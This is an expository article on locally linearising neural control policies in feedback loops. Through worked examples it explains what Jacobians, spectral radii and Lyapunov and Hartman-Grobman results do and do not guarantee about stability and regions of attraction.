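# Local linearisation of neural policies: what spectral radius and growth-rate measures can and cannot guarantee

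## Background: a policy in its feedback loop and the linear map that approximates it

A neural policy is a neural network that takes in the state of a system, or an observation of it, and returns an action, such as a steering angle, a motor torque or a move in a game. Each action changes the state, and the changed state becomes the network's next input. To study how such a loop behaves, researchers often approximate it near one state by a matrix, which is called local linearisation. They then reduce the matrix to a single number, commonly the spectral radius, that describes how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. Engineers were already using this approach in the nineteenth century on machines whose equations they could write down. When the loop contains a trained network, it is less obvious how much we can conclude from such a number.

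### The loop

The state is the list of numbers that fixes how the system will evolve. For a trolley on a rail these could be its position and its velocity. The policy turns the state into an action, the environment turns the state and the action into the next state, and the closed loop is the two together. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, write it as s(k+1) = T(s(k), π(s(k))), with π for the policy and T for the environment. Folding both into one function F gives

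x(t+1) = F(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state at step t. Whatever the loop does from a given start, it does by applying F again and again.

That equation requires x to contain everything that affects the next state. A recurrent policy carries a memory from step to step, so it can act differently at the same position and velocity depending on what came before. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the environment's state s and the network's memory h into one joint state, x = (s, h). F also has to return one definite next state, but many policies are random, at least during training. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (Preiss, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), for example, defines a policy as a map from states to probability distributions over actions. To get F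 from such a policy, one has to fix the noise or take the average action, and F then describes the simplified loop.

### One matrix, worked through

Take the trolley, with position p and velocity v, and let one step last half a second. The policy is a network with a single neuron, which sets the change of velocity to −tanh(0.1p + 0.6v). Near zero the tanh function is almost a straight line of slope 1, and further out it flattens towards 1 or −1, so the policy pushes the trolley back towards p = 0 with an effort that never exceeds 1. The whole loop is

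```
next p = p + 0.5 v
next v = v - tanh(0.1 p + 0.6 v)
```

For a function of one number, the derivative at a point is the slope of the straight line that fits best there. "Best" has an exact meaning: the error of that line shrinks faster than the distance from the point. When a function has several inputs and several outputs, a matrix takes the place of the slope. This is the Jacobian J, which holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input. For a small deviation d from a state x,

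F(x + d) = F(x) + J(x)d + remainder,

and the remainder divided by the length of d goes to zero as d does.

The Jacobian of a loop has a contribution from each half. By the chain rule it is the environment's derivative with respect to the state, plus the environment's derivative with respect to the action times the policy's derivative with respect to the state. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, compute this sum for neural controllers. For the trolley at rest at p = 0 it comes to

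```
J = |  1.0   0.5 |
    | -0.1   0.4 |
```

The top row comes from the mechanics alone. The next deviation in position is the current one plus half the deviation in velocity. The policy enters in the bottom row, where −0.1 is its response to position. It also removes 0.6 of any velocity deviation, which leaves the 0.4.

The approximation gets worse farther from the origin. If the trolley starts at rest one unit from the origin, the matrix gives a next velocity of −0.1, and the true value is −0.0997. From ten units away, the matrix gives −1 and the true value is −0.76, so a tenfold increase in distance increases the error about 700-fold. The matrix also depends on the point where it is evaluated. At p = 20, again at rest, the neuron is close to its limit and hardly responds to small changes, so the bottom row of the Jacobian is roughly −0.007 and 0.958.

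An eigenvector is a direction along which a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips vectors, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it scales them. The matrix J at the origin has two such directions. It sends (5, −1) to (4.5, −0.9), a factor of 0.9, and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), a factor of 0.5. Every other deviation is a combination of these two. A displacement of one unit with no velocity, for example, is a quarter of (5, −1) minus a quarter of (1, −1). After ten applications of J, the (1, −1) part has shrunk to a thousandth of its size, while the (5, −1) part keeps 35%, which leaves about (0.44, −0.09). The trolley is then moving slowly back to the origin, almost exactly along the (5, −1) direction. Eigenvalues can also come in pairs of complex numbers, in which case the deviation spirals, and their absolute value is the factor by which the spiral widens or narrows per step.

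The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here 0.9. For linear loops, Preiss and colleagues write it as ρ(A + BK), where A is the environment's own matrix, B the effect of the action and K a linear policy. If this same J is applied repeatedly, almost any deviation eventually shrinks by about 10% a step. At p = 20 the spectral radius is 0.98. Both values are snapshot spectral radii, because each comes from the matrix at a single state.

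The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which applying it once can lengthen any deviation. For J it is about 1.12. The deviation that grows most, by 12% in one step, is a trolley that is off to one side and still moving outwards, with position and velocity in the proportion 0.88 to 0.48. J can have a norm above 1 and a spectral radius below 1 because the norm describes growth over one step and the spectral radius describes growth over many. The norm also depends on how length is measured, so changing the units of velocity but not position changes the norm, while the eigenvalues stay the same.

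Many papers describe motion by its rate of change, dx/dt = f(x), instead of in steps. The eigenvalues are then rates, and the stability condition changes from absolute values below 1 to real parts below 0. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a textbook summary, states that a linear system settles to rest exactly when all its eigenvalues have strictly negative real parts. The two conditions agree because a rate μ acting for a time h multiplies a deviation by e^(μh), which has absolute value below 1 exactly when the real part of μ is negative. The trolley's factor of 0.9 per half-second corresponds to a rate of −0.21 per second.

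Some researchers instead rewrite F(x) exactly as a matrix A(x) times x, the "state-dependent coefficient" form in the tutorial by Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*. Others compute Lyapunov exponents, which average the growth rate along a whole trajectory.

### Where trajectories end up

A fixed point is a state that F maps to itself, such as the trolley at rest at the origin. A cycle is a finite sequence of states that the loop repeats. Each state on a cycle is a fixed point of the map that applies F for one full period, so methods for fixed points also work for cycles.

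Trained policies do produce cycles. Li and colleagues ran recurrent policies on mazes and simple video games in which the agent returns to the start whenever an episode ends but keeps its memory. After a few episodes, the memory traced the same closed curve in every episode. When they pushed the memory off that curve, it usually returned quickly. In two of the games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where enemies and prey move on their own, the return could take much longer.

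An attractor is a set of states towards which nearby trajectories converge. It may be a point, a cycle or something more complicated, and it may lie outside the states the designer intended. Nasir and Zenati search for "trap" states, which are attractors away from the goal where an agent gets stuck. They found serious flaws of this kind in policies whose reward scores looked fine.

A fixed point is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. More exactly, for any tolerance, however small, there is a starting distance within which every trajectory stays inside that tolerance forever. The fixed point is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough also converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to it, and this region can be large or tiny. For example, if the loop squares a single number at each step,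 zero is an asymptotically stable fixed point whose region of attraction is every number strictly between −1 and 1. Starting at 0.9 gives 0.81, then 0.66, and the values continue towards zero. Starting at 1.1 gives 1.21, then 1.46, and the values grow without bound.

This notion of stability goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. *Problème général de la stabilité du mouvement* (Liapounoff, 1907), the French version of a work he published in 1892, always defines stability with respect to chosen quantities. In his example of a body on a circular orbit, the distance from the centre and the speed are stable because a small push changes them only a little, but the coordinates are unstable because the pushed body takes a slightly different time to go round and drifts further and further from where it would have been.

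### From Lyapunov to neural networks

When Lyapunov wrote his memoir, the standard way to decide whether a motion was stable was to drop every term above the first order and study the remaining linear equations. Thomson and Tait did this in their treatise, as did Routh in his. Lyapunov objected that nothing justifies this in advance, because it substitutes a different problem that may have no connection to the original. He set out to find the cases in which the first approximation does settle the question, and to supply other methods for at least some of the rest. Later mathematicians, including Oskar Perron in 1928, continued this work, according to *Convergence of numerical ODE solvers and Lyapunov's theory of stability*. The work came to include linear equations whose coefficients change with time.

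The approach reached neural networks partly through the study of small artificial agents. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, Randall Beer used a genetic algorithm to evolve a simulated nervous system that catches circles and avoids diamonds. He analysed brain, body and environment as one coupled system before turning to the individual neurons. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) looked for states where a trained recurrent network is still or nearly still, linearised the network there, and tried to infer its mechanism from the resulting matrices. According to *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), the hypothesis behind this method is that the linearised dynamics around such states describe well how trained networks solve their tasks.

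Li and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of a Jacobian at each of 50 successive steps for a maze-running agent that had settled into its cycle. All the eigenvalues had negative real parts. They left the incoming observations out of the calculation, so the result describes only the network's memory, without feedback from the environment.

Linearising a neural policy is useful mostly because it describes the feedback loop with a small matrix, however many weights the network has. The network that Nasir and Zenati trained takes in two coordinates and has hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, which gives it more than 65,000 weights, not counting the output layer. The Jacobian of its loop has four entries. A policy with millions of weights acting on the same two coordinates would also have four, since the size of the matrix depends only on the size of the state. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors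 of this matrix describe the loop in terms a person can picture, such as which disturbances fade, which persist, and at what rate.

Checking a policy's actions one at a time can miss how the feedback loop behaves. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues trained networks to imitate the optimal controller of an unstable fluid-like system with 64 state variables. Some of the networks scored well on test data but failed to stabilise the system, including one that followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then went unstable. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected a given action, are also limited in this way. Li and colleagues point out that these maps mainly explain individual actions and leave the longer strategy unexplained. In *SALSA-RL*, Li and Maulik (2025) want a stability number that can be used to flag risky behaviour before the agent acts, though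 they describe their measure as a diagnostic proxy and not a guarantee of physical safety.

### From the number to a verdict

Suppose that someone computes the trolley's matrix, finds a spectral radius of 0.9, and concludes that the trolley is safe. Between the number and the conclusion lie six claims:

1. The matrix describes the loop, policy and environment together, near the state in question.
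2. Its summary number describes what happens to a deviation over several steps.
3. The linear verdict holds for the nonlinear loop.
4. It holds beyond the states at which someone computed a matrix.
5. The model that supplied the derivatives matches the world.
6. Stability amounts to safety.

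## Which matrix is measured: Jacobians, fitted models and state-dependent factorisations

Researchers use the word "linearisation" for at least five different matrices, so the one they analyse may not describe the closed loop. The five are the Jacobian of the closed loop, the Jacobian of the policy by itself, the Jacobian of a recurrent policy's memory, a linear model fitted to recorded data, and the matrix A(x) in a state-dependent factorisation f(x) = A(x)x. Only the closed-loop Jacobian is, by definition, the matrix that maps a small deviation at one step to the deviation at the next. Researchers compute the others because the environment's equations are often unavailable or because another matrix is more convenient for designing a controller. But the spectral radius of one of these other matrices measures something other than the local growth of deviations in the closed loop.

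### The closed loop and the policy on its own

At a given state, let A be the environment's derivative with respect to the state, B its derivative with respect to the action, and K the derivative of the policy. A small shift d of the state moves the action by Kd and the next state by Ad + BKd, up to a remainder, so

J = A + BK.

For the trolley at rest at the origin, the three ingredients are

```
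A = | 1   0.5 |     B = | 0 |     K = | -0.1  -0.6 |
    | 0   1   |         | 1 |
```

and A + BK is the matrix with spectral radius 0.9. Control papers often write the policy as u = −Kx, which turns the formula into A − BK.

K is the policy's Jacobian. It has one row for each action and one column for each state variable, so it is usually not square and therefore has no eigenvalues. The robot in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has 36 state variables and 12 joint commands, so K is a 12-by-36 matrix. Its norm is still a fair measure of how sharply the policy reacts to a small change in what it observes.

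How sharply a policy reacts to the state does not determine whether deviations shrink or grow in the closed loop. For example, the policy u = −0.5x can control two different environments, which control engineers call "plants". It turns the plant x' = 1.2x + u into x' = 0.7x and the plant x' = 1.6x + u into x' = 1.1x, where the prime marks the next value. After ten steps, a deviation has shrunk to 3% of its original size in the first loop and grown to 2.6 times its original size in the second. Both loops use the same policy, so no measurement of the policy alone could distinguish them. A less reactive policy is not necessarily safer either. With a policy that always returns zero (K = 0), deviations grow without bound in both plants.

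### The memory of a recurrent policy

A recurrent policy tempts people into a similar shortcut, because its memory is a dynamical system in its own right, with a square Jacobian and proper eigenvalues. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, give a clean case of what this leaves out. They trained recurrent networks to push a mass to a target and bring it to rest there, letting the network observe the position but not the velocity. The memory h follows h' = φ(Wh + my'), where W holds the recurrent weights, m the input weights and y' the newly observed position. The action is zᵀh. If φ is linear, the hidden-state Jacobian, with the observation held fixed, is simply W. Stacking the mass and the memory into one state gives the matrix of the whole loop:

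```
P = |  A     B zᵀ |
    |  m C A   W  |
```

Here C picks out the position. The top right block gives the memory's effect on the mass, and the bottom left block gives the mass's effect on the memory. Neither block is zero in a working feedback loop, but if either were, the eigenvalues of P would just be those of A and W combined.

Early in training, the networks learned to push against the current position while the recurrent weights hardly changed. Ger and Barak therefore set W to zero in their analysis of this stage, and found that the relevant eigenvalues are 1 ± √σ, where σ measures the overlap between the output weights and the input weights. Any nonzero σ, positive or negative, puts at least one of these outside the unit circle, so the loop is unstable even though W has spectral radius 0. The loss then plateaued until the networks had learned to infer velocity, and the plateau ended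 as the leading eigenvalues of P dropped below 1 in absolute value. Ger and Barak conclude that understanding the course of learning requires following the eigenvalues of the coupled system, not those of the network alone.

The opposite error is possible too. Their equations allow the following loop with two memory neurons, a and b, which is a direct calculation and not one of their trained networks:

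```
next p = p + v
next v = v - 1.75 a + 2 b
next a = next p
next b = 2 a - 1.5 b
```

With the observation held fixed, the memory has spectral radius 1.5, and b would flip sign and grow by half at every step. The full loop has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so its state decays quickly to zero. The eigenvalues that Li and colleagues computed for their maze agent's memory therefore do not show whether the agent and maze together return to the cycle.

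### Matrices fitted to data

When no one can write down the environment's equations, A and B have to come from data. Watter, Springenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Embed to Control*, did this for simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum, that the controller observes only as images. One network compresses the image into a short list of numbers z, the latent state. Another takes z and returns two matrices and an offset, which predict the next latent state as

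z' = A(z)z + B(z)u + o(z).

Training adjusts the networks to make the predictions match what comes next, using 15,000 randomly sampled transitions for the pendulum. For a given z, the prediction is linear in the action, so B(z) is the model's derivative with respect to the action. A(z) need not be the model's derivative with respect to the state, because A, B and o also depend on z.

Suppose the state z is a single number and the correct prediction is z' = z². Both A = z with no offset and A = 2z with the offset −z² predict it perfectly. At z = 0.8 the first gives a factor of 0.8 and the second a factor of 1.6, on opposite sides of 1. Both factors are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The first is the change in the state itself, which shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64. The second is the change in the gap between neighbouring states such as 0.80 and 0.81, which grows from 0.010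 to 0.016. Only the second is a derivative, and accurate predictions alone are not enough to single it out.

The form of the model can also fix some of the eigenvalues before it is fitted. To save parameters, Watter and colleagues suggest taking A as the identity matrix plus the product of a column vector and a row vector. By direct calculation, all but one of the eigenvalues of such a matrix equal 1. With two or more latent variables, its spectral radius therefore cannot fall below 1, regardless of the pendulum's dynamics.

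They also tried a variant that learns a nonlinear function for the next latent state and differentiates it during planning. This does produce the model's Jacobian, although a model can predict well and still have the wrong derivatives. In either variant, the closed-loop matrix must still include the policy's contribution, BK. Li and Maulik's SALSA-RL also uses a learned matrix, which governs how the actions evolve.

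Ger and Barak used a simpler method. They recorded states and actions from their nonlinear networks and fitted the two gains that best predict the action from position and velocity, then used these gains to plot each network on a map of stable and unstable linear controllers. They call this an approximation that is exact only for a linear network with effectively two-dimensional dynamics. Such a fit averages over the states in the data. For example, if the trolley is recorded at rest at −10, 0 and 10, the best straight-line fit to its response to position has slope −0.076, whereas the derivative at the origin is −0.1. The averaged slope may well describe large excursions better, but theorems about fixed points require the derivative.

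### Writing the map as a matrix times the state

The choice A = z with no offset is already a state-dependent factorisation. Such a factorisation looks more trustworthy than a Jacobian because A(x)x equals f(x) with no remainder, however far x is from the origin. A suitable A(x) exists for every smooth f with f(0) = 0, and a formula in Tsukamoto and colleagues' tutorial produces one by averaging the Jacobian along the straight line from the origin to x.

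In two or more dimensions, infinitely many matrices A(x) give the same product A(x)x. Adding any matrix N(x) for which N(x)x = 0 leaves the product unchanged but can change the eigenvalues a great deal. Tsukamoto and colleagues give two different matrices for a single controlled system, and any weighted average of the two is also valid.

They can raise a false alarm. The map f(x) = 0.5x halves every vector in the plane. It also equals A(x)x with

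```
A(x) = | 0.5 + x2   -x1 |
       |    0       0.5 |
```

since the two extra terms cancel when the matrix acts on x. Direct calculation gives the eigenvalues 0.5 + x2 and 0.5, so at x2 = 1 the spectral radius is 1.5, for a map under which everything shrinks.

They can also hide an explosion. Let R be a quarter turn and f(x) = 2Rx, which rotates each vector by 90 degrees and doubles its length. Away from the origin we can write

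A(x) = 2(Rx)xᵀ / |x|².

This matrix sends x to 2Rx, as required, and sends everything perpendicular to x to zero. Since Rx is perpendicular to x, applying the same matrix twice gives zero, so its spectral radius is 0 at every state where it is defined. But the loop never applies the same matrix twice in a row, because the matrix turns with the state, and the state's length doubles at every step.

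A factorisation of this second kind leaves no choice of matrix at the origin if A(x) is continuous there, because A(0) must equal the Jacobian J(0). For any vector v and nonzero scalar t, f(tv)/t = A(tv)v. As t tends to zero, the left side tends to J(0)v and the right side to A(0)v, so the two matrices are equal.

Elsewhere the two matrices can disagree even when the factorisation is a sensible one. Tsukamoto and colleagues discuss the continuous-time system

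dx1/dt = −x1 + x1x2, dx2/dt = −x1² − x2,

with the factorisation [[−1, x1], [−x1, −1]]. Its eigenvalues have real part −1 at every state, and every trajectory does approach the origin, at a rate of exactly 1. The Jacobian at the point (0, 3) nevertheless has an eigenvalue of +2, by direct calculation. Two trajectories that start close together there, differing slightly in x1, at first move apart while both head for the origin. In this case the factorisation happens to give the right verdict about convergence. What earns that verdict is a separate fact, that the distance to the origin decreases at every moment, and the eigenvalues alone would not have established it.

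Factorisations are mainly a tool for building controllers. *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Saluzzi, 2026) analyses a method that freezes A(x) at the current state, computes the best feedback for the frozen linear system, applies it briefly and repeats. Saluzzi notes that the choice of factorisation can greatly affect the accuracy of the result, and that people often choose by rule of thumb. In *Exponential Stability and Stabilization of Extended Linearizations*, Benner and Heiland (2016) prove that, in continuous time, stable matrices A(x) imply decay if the motion stays in a bounded region and the matrix changes slowly enough along it. How slowly depends on how fast each frozen system decays and how much it may grow beforehand. In the quarter-turn example, by contrast, the matrix changes completely at every step.

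### Language models at a fixed prompt

Language models also have Jacobians. They turn each token, a word or a piece of one, into a vector called an embedding, and compute the probability of each possible next token from the whole sequence. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score how much a token influenced the prediction by taking the ordinary derivative, at one prompt, of the model's final hidden vector with respect to that token's embedding.

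Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, factorises a network's output into matrices called "detached Jacobians", which are different from the ordinary Jacobian. The method freezes the nonlinear factors inside the network, such as the attention weights and the normalisation, at their values for one prompt, leaving one matrix per input token. Multiplying these matrices by the embeddings and adding the results reproduces the output with a relative error of about one in a million, in models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied in the same way, does not reproduce the output. Golden points out that the detached matrices are very different a short distance from the prompt, and the paper later appeared in a journal under the more careful title *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025). The activation function Swish(x),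 which is x times a gate, sigmoid(x), shows how much the detached and ordinary Jacobians can differ. At x = −2, by direct calculation, the frozen gate is 0.12 and the derivative is −0.09, so they have opposite signs.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) study a tool from Anthropic that averages Jacobians over many prompts and positions. They warn that the average need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. For example, [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]] both have spectral radius 0, but their average has spectral radius 1.

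All of these matrices describe a single pass through the network. To write text, a model picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. If the random numbers are fixed, so that this loop is a deterministic map, a small change to an embedding either leaves the chosen token the same or switches it to another. The derivative of the appended token is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches, so it does not help in judging whether two conversations will diverge. Golden makes the related point that real inputs occupy only scattered points in the space of embeddings.

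### Changing the coordinates

Away from fixed points, the eigenvalues of even the correct Jacobian of the correct loop depend on the choice of coordinates. The Jacobian maps a deviation at x to a deviation at a different state, F(x), and coordinates can scale deviations differently at the two states. For example, the map x' = 2x for positive x has derivative 2. In the coordinate y = ln x, the same motion becomes y' = y + ln 2, with derivative 1. In the coordinate y = 1/x, it becomes y' = y/2, with derivative 0.5. The snapshot spectral radius can therefore be above, equal to or below 1 for the same motion, depending on the coordinate.

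In general, let G(x) be the Jacobian of the change of coordinates. The loop's Jacobian in the new coordinates is

G(F(x)) J(x) G(x)⁻¹.

The same product appears in Tsukamoto and colleagues' condition for contraction in discrete time. If G is constant, as it is for a change of units or a rotation of the axes, the eigenvalues stay the same. A nonlinear change of coordinates can change the eigenvalues, and learned latent spaces usually involve one. Two encoders trained on the same pendulum can therefore give different snapshot spectral radii at the same physical state, even if both models are perfect.

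At a fixed point, F(x) = x, so J is multiplied by G on the left and by the inverse of the same G on the right. The product GJG⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as J, because it multiplies Gv by λ whenever J multiplies v by λ. The example of x' = 2x does not contradict this, because its fixed point is 0, where neither ln x nor 1/x is defined.

A change of coordinates also preserves the eigenvalues of the Jacobian product over a full cycle, for the same reason. When the Jacobians of all the steps are multiplied, each interior G cancels with its inverse, leaving only G at one end of the product and its inverse at the other. For instance, the map x' = 1/x alternates between 2 and 0.5, where its derivatives are −0.25 and −4. In the coordinate ln x, both derivatives are −1. The product over the cycle is 1 in both coordinates.

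Zhang and colleagues rely on this for walking. The robot's velocities jump each time a foot strikes the ground, so the loop has no ordinary Jacobian at that instant. They linearise the jump separately and multiply its matrix with those for the smooth motion before and after, continuing through a whole stride. This gives the Jacobian of the return map, which takes the robot's state at one landing of a chosen foot to its state at that foot's next landing. A steady gait is a fixed point of this map, and it is stable if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. This condition does not depend on whether one describes the legs by joint angles or foot positions.

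## At a fixed point: what a spectral radius below one proves, and how far it reaches

If the Jacobian of a nonlinear loop at a fixed point has a spectral radius below 1, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to that point. The proof is short and applies to neural policies, but it doesn't establish how close is sufficient.

### Lyapunov's indirect method

Let x* be a fixed point of F, and let J be the Jacobian there. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove the version of Lyapunov's result for loops that advance in steps:

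1. If every eigenvalue of J has absolute value below 1, the fixed point is asymptotically stable.
2. If some eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the fixed point is unstable.

(The printed theorem compares the eigenvalues with 0, a misprint for 1.) Neither case covers a matrix with a spectral radius of exactly 1.

The state x* must be a true fixed point. The trolley at rest at p = 20 has a snapshot spectral radius of 0.98, but it moves to the origin and does not return. A trained policy can easily violate this condition, because a network rarely outputs the exact action that would hold the system at the goal state. For example, the loop x' = 0.9x + 0.01 has derivative 0.9 at the intended goal x = 0, but it settles at 0.1, ten times the offset of a single step. Along a moving trajectory, the matrix changes from step to step, so the analysis needs products of matrices and a different theorem.

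F must also be differentiable at x*, which holds if the network uses smooth activation functions such as tanh and the environment is smooth too. F may not be differentiable there if the network uses ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z.

Deviations can grow before they shrink, as the trolley's can, so the proof of the first statement measures length differently. We can write each deviation as a(5, −1) + b(1, −1), using the two eigenvectors of the trolley's matrix, and define its length as |a| + |b|. The matrix multiplies a by 0.9 and b by 0.5, so every deviation shrinks to at most 0.9 of its length. Cătinaş (2009) recalls in *Estimating the radius of an attraction ball* that for any matrix, one can find a norm in which the largest stretching factor is as close to the spectral radius as one likes. When the spectral radius of J is below 1, there is therefore a norm in which J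 shrinks every vector to at most q times its length, for some fixed q below 1.

In that norm, the next deviation is at most q|d| plus the remainder. The remainder shrinks faster than d, so within some distance r of the fixed point it is at most (1 − q)|d|/2. Each step from within r therefore multiplies the deviation by at most (1 + q)/2, which is below 1. The deviation stays within r, so the same bound applies at every later step and the trajectory converges to the fixed point. Bof and colleagues use the same idea with the squared length xᵀPx, where the matrix P solves a linear equation built from J.

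### When the spectral radius is exactly 1

If J neither shrinks nor stretches the deviation, the outcome depends on the remainder. The loops x' = x − x³ and x' = x + x³ both have derivative 1 at zero. *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps* (Simpson, 2016) gives the first as an example of a stable fixed point. This loop converges very slowly, taking almost 5,000 steps to get from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas x' = 0.9x takes 22. The second loop, a textbook example that Cătinaş cites, moves away from zero and, also starting from 0.1, passes 1 after a little over 50 steps.

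An eigenvalue of exactly 1 would be a coincidence in most trained loops, but some have one by construction. If the trolley's policy is −tanh(0.6v), which responds only to velocity, the trolley brakes to a stop regardless of its position. Every resting position is then a fixed point, and the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.4. The origin is stable, but a displaced trolley never returns to it.

### What the Hartman-Grobman theorem adds

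A fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian has absolute value 1. For a hyperbolic fixed point of a smooth map with a smooth inverse, the Hartman-Grobman theorem provides a continuous change of coordinates h, with a continuous inverse, that makes the loop exactly linear nearby:

h(F(x)) = J h(x).

Hartman and Grobman found the theorem independently, and Palis and Pugh later extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *A generalized Grobman-Hartman theorem* (2020).

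For a stable fixed point, the Hartman-Grobman theorem adds little to Lyapunov's result. It is more informative about saddles, where some eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value and others above. Lyapunov's method shows only that a saddle is unstable. The theorem shows that the nonlinear loop has the same layout near the saddle as the linear one, with a curve or surface of starting states that converge, surrounded by states that eventually leave the neighbourhood.

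The change of coordinates h need not be differentiable, so it may distort distances severely. For example, raising |x| to the power 6.6 and keeping the sign of x turns the loop x' = 0.9x into x' = 0.5x, although the first takes 22 steps to shrink a deviation tenfold and the second takes 4. *A generalized global Hartman-Grobman theorem for asymptotically stable semiflows* (2025) considers such a pair in continuous time. Eigenvalues at a fixed point are guaranteed to stay the same only if the change of coordinates is differentiable in both directions. Tang (2026), in *Hölder regularity of Hartman-Grobman theorem on vector bundle*, notes that the Hartman-Grobman theorem needs no condition on the eigenvalues beyond hyperbolicity when the coordinates only have to be continuous. Standard theorems that provide smoother coordinates also require the eigenvalues to satisfy a list of polynomial inequalities,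 as *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman* (2015) explains.

The matrix must also be invertible, as *Topological shadowing and the Grobman-Hartman Theorem* (Zgliczyński, 2014) states. It therefore cannot have an eigenvalue of 0, which is common in networks. The loop with two memory neurons in the previous section has one, because neuron a overwrites its old value at every step. Lyapunov's method does not require invertibility, so it is usually the better result to cite for a neural policy.

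Both theorems hold only in some neighbourhood of the fixed point, and neither specifies its size. *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman* calls Hartman-Grobman inadequate for trajectories that travel far from the fixed point and then return. In continuous time, *Global linearization of asymptotically stable systems without hyperbolicity* (2025) extends the linearising coordinates to the whole region of attraction, even without hyperbolicity. But that result assumes the fixed point is asymptotically stable, and one still has to find the region's boundary.

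A stable linearisation proves only local stability, even when a system has just one equilibrium. *Extending Jacobian matrix in proving stability for nonlinear systems with one equilibrium* (2024) asserts that it proves global stability in that case, but there are counterexamples in both discrete and continuous time. In discrete time, the loop x' = −0.9x − x³ has its only fixed point at 0, where the spectral radius is 0.9, but every trajectory that starts farther than 0.316 from 0 diverges, flipping sign at each step. In continuous time, the paper's setting, a counterexample is a point in the plane that circles the origin at constant angular speed while its distance r from the origin obeys dr/dt = −r + r³. The origin is the only equilibrium and is stable, but every trajectory that starts outside the unit circle spirals away.

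### How large the neighbourhood is

With more information about the remainder, the proof gives a definite radius. Place the fixed point at 0, and suppose that in the chosen norm J shrinks every vector by at least the factor q and the remainder is at most (L/2)|x|². Then

|x'| ≤ q|x| + (L/2)|x|² = (q + L|x|/2)|x|.

The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when |x| < 2(1 − q)/L. Every starting point within that distance therefore moves closer to the fixed point at each step and converges to it. Cătinaş derives this formula, where L is a bound on how fast the Jacobian changes with position. In one dimension, L is the largest absolute value of the second derivative.

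The formula is exact for the squaring loop x' = x². There q is 0 and L is 2, so the guaranteed radius is 1, which is where convergence ends. The formula can also greatly underestimate the radius. For x' = x³, every start within 1 of the fixed point at 0 converges, but the second derivative is 6x, which grows with x. Bounding it over the range from −10 to 10 gives L = 60 and a guaranteed radius of only 0.033. Cătinaş warns about this effect with the same function.

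For the trolley, with length measured as |a| + |b|, q is 0.9 and direct calculation gives L = 0.29. The formula guarantees convergence for lengths below 0.69, which covers a trolley released at rest within about 1.4 units of the origin. Stepping through the equations shows that a trolley released at rest ten units away also returns to the origin.

The spectral radius contains no information about L. Consider the family of loops

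x' = 0.9x + cx², with c > 0.

The derivative at 0 is 0.9 for every c, but the loop has a second fixed point at 0.1/c. Positive starting values below this point shrink towards 0, and those above it grow without bound. Positive starting values therefore converge to 0 only if they are below 0.1 when c = 1, or below 0.001 when c = 100. From x = 0.05, the loop with c = 1 moves to 0.0475 and continues towards 0. The loop with c = 100 moves to 0.295, then to 9.0, and diverges.

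These loops could come from the same plant, x' = x + u, under policies u = −0.1x + cx² with different values of c. The policies have identical Jacobians at the goal, so linear analysis there cannot distinguish the one that tolerates a disturbance of 0.05 from the one that does not. A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that all states within some neighbourhood of the goal converge to it, but does not give the size of that neighbourhood, which can be smaller than the noise in a sensor.

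With L = 2c, the formula gives 0.1/c, which is exact on the positive side. On the negative side, the loop converges from starting points out to −1/c, ten times as far. The formula underestimates this side because it gives the radius of a ball centred on the fixed point, which can extend only to the nearest edge of the region of convergence.

Balint, Kaslik and colleagues (2004) find the rest of the region of attraction by working backwards. They start from a ball inside the region, add every state that enters the ball in one step, then every state that enters it in two, and so on. Each state in the region is added after finitely many rounds. For c = 1 and the ball from −0.1 to 0.1, the first round adds the starting states between −0.13 and −0.1 and also those between −1 and −0.77, which skip the states between −0.77 and −0.13. The fourth round adds −0.5.

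### Inside one region of a ReLU network

A ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Each on-off pattern corresponds to a region of the state space in which the policy is exactly affine, meaning that its output is a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed offset. If the environment is affine too, the linear approximation of the loop is exact until the state crosses the region's boundary.

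The plant x' = 1.2x + u from the previous section shows what happens at a boundary. Let the policy be −0.5x as before, but limit its action to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

u = 1 − max(0, 0.5x + 1) + max(0, 0.5x − 1).

Such a construction is always possible because, by a theorem in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026), every continuous policy made of finitely many affine pieces can be written exactly as a ReLU network.

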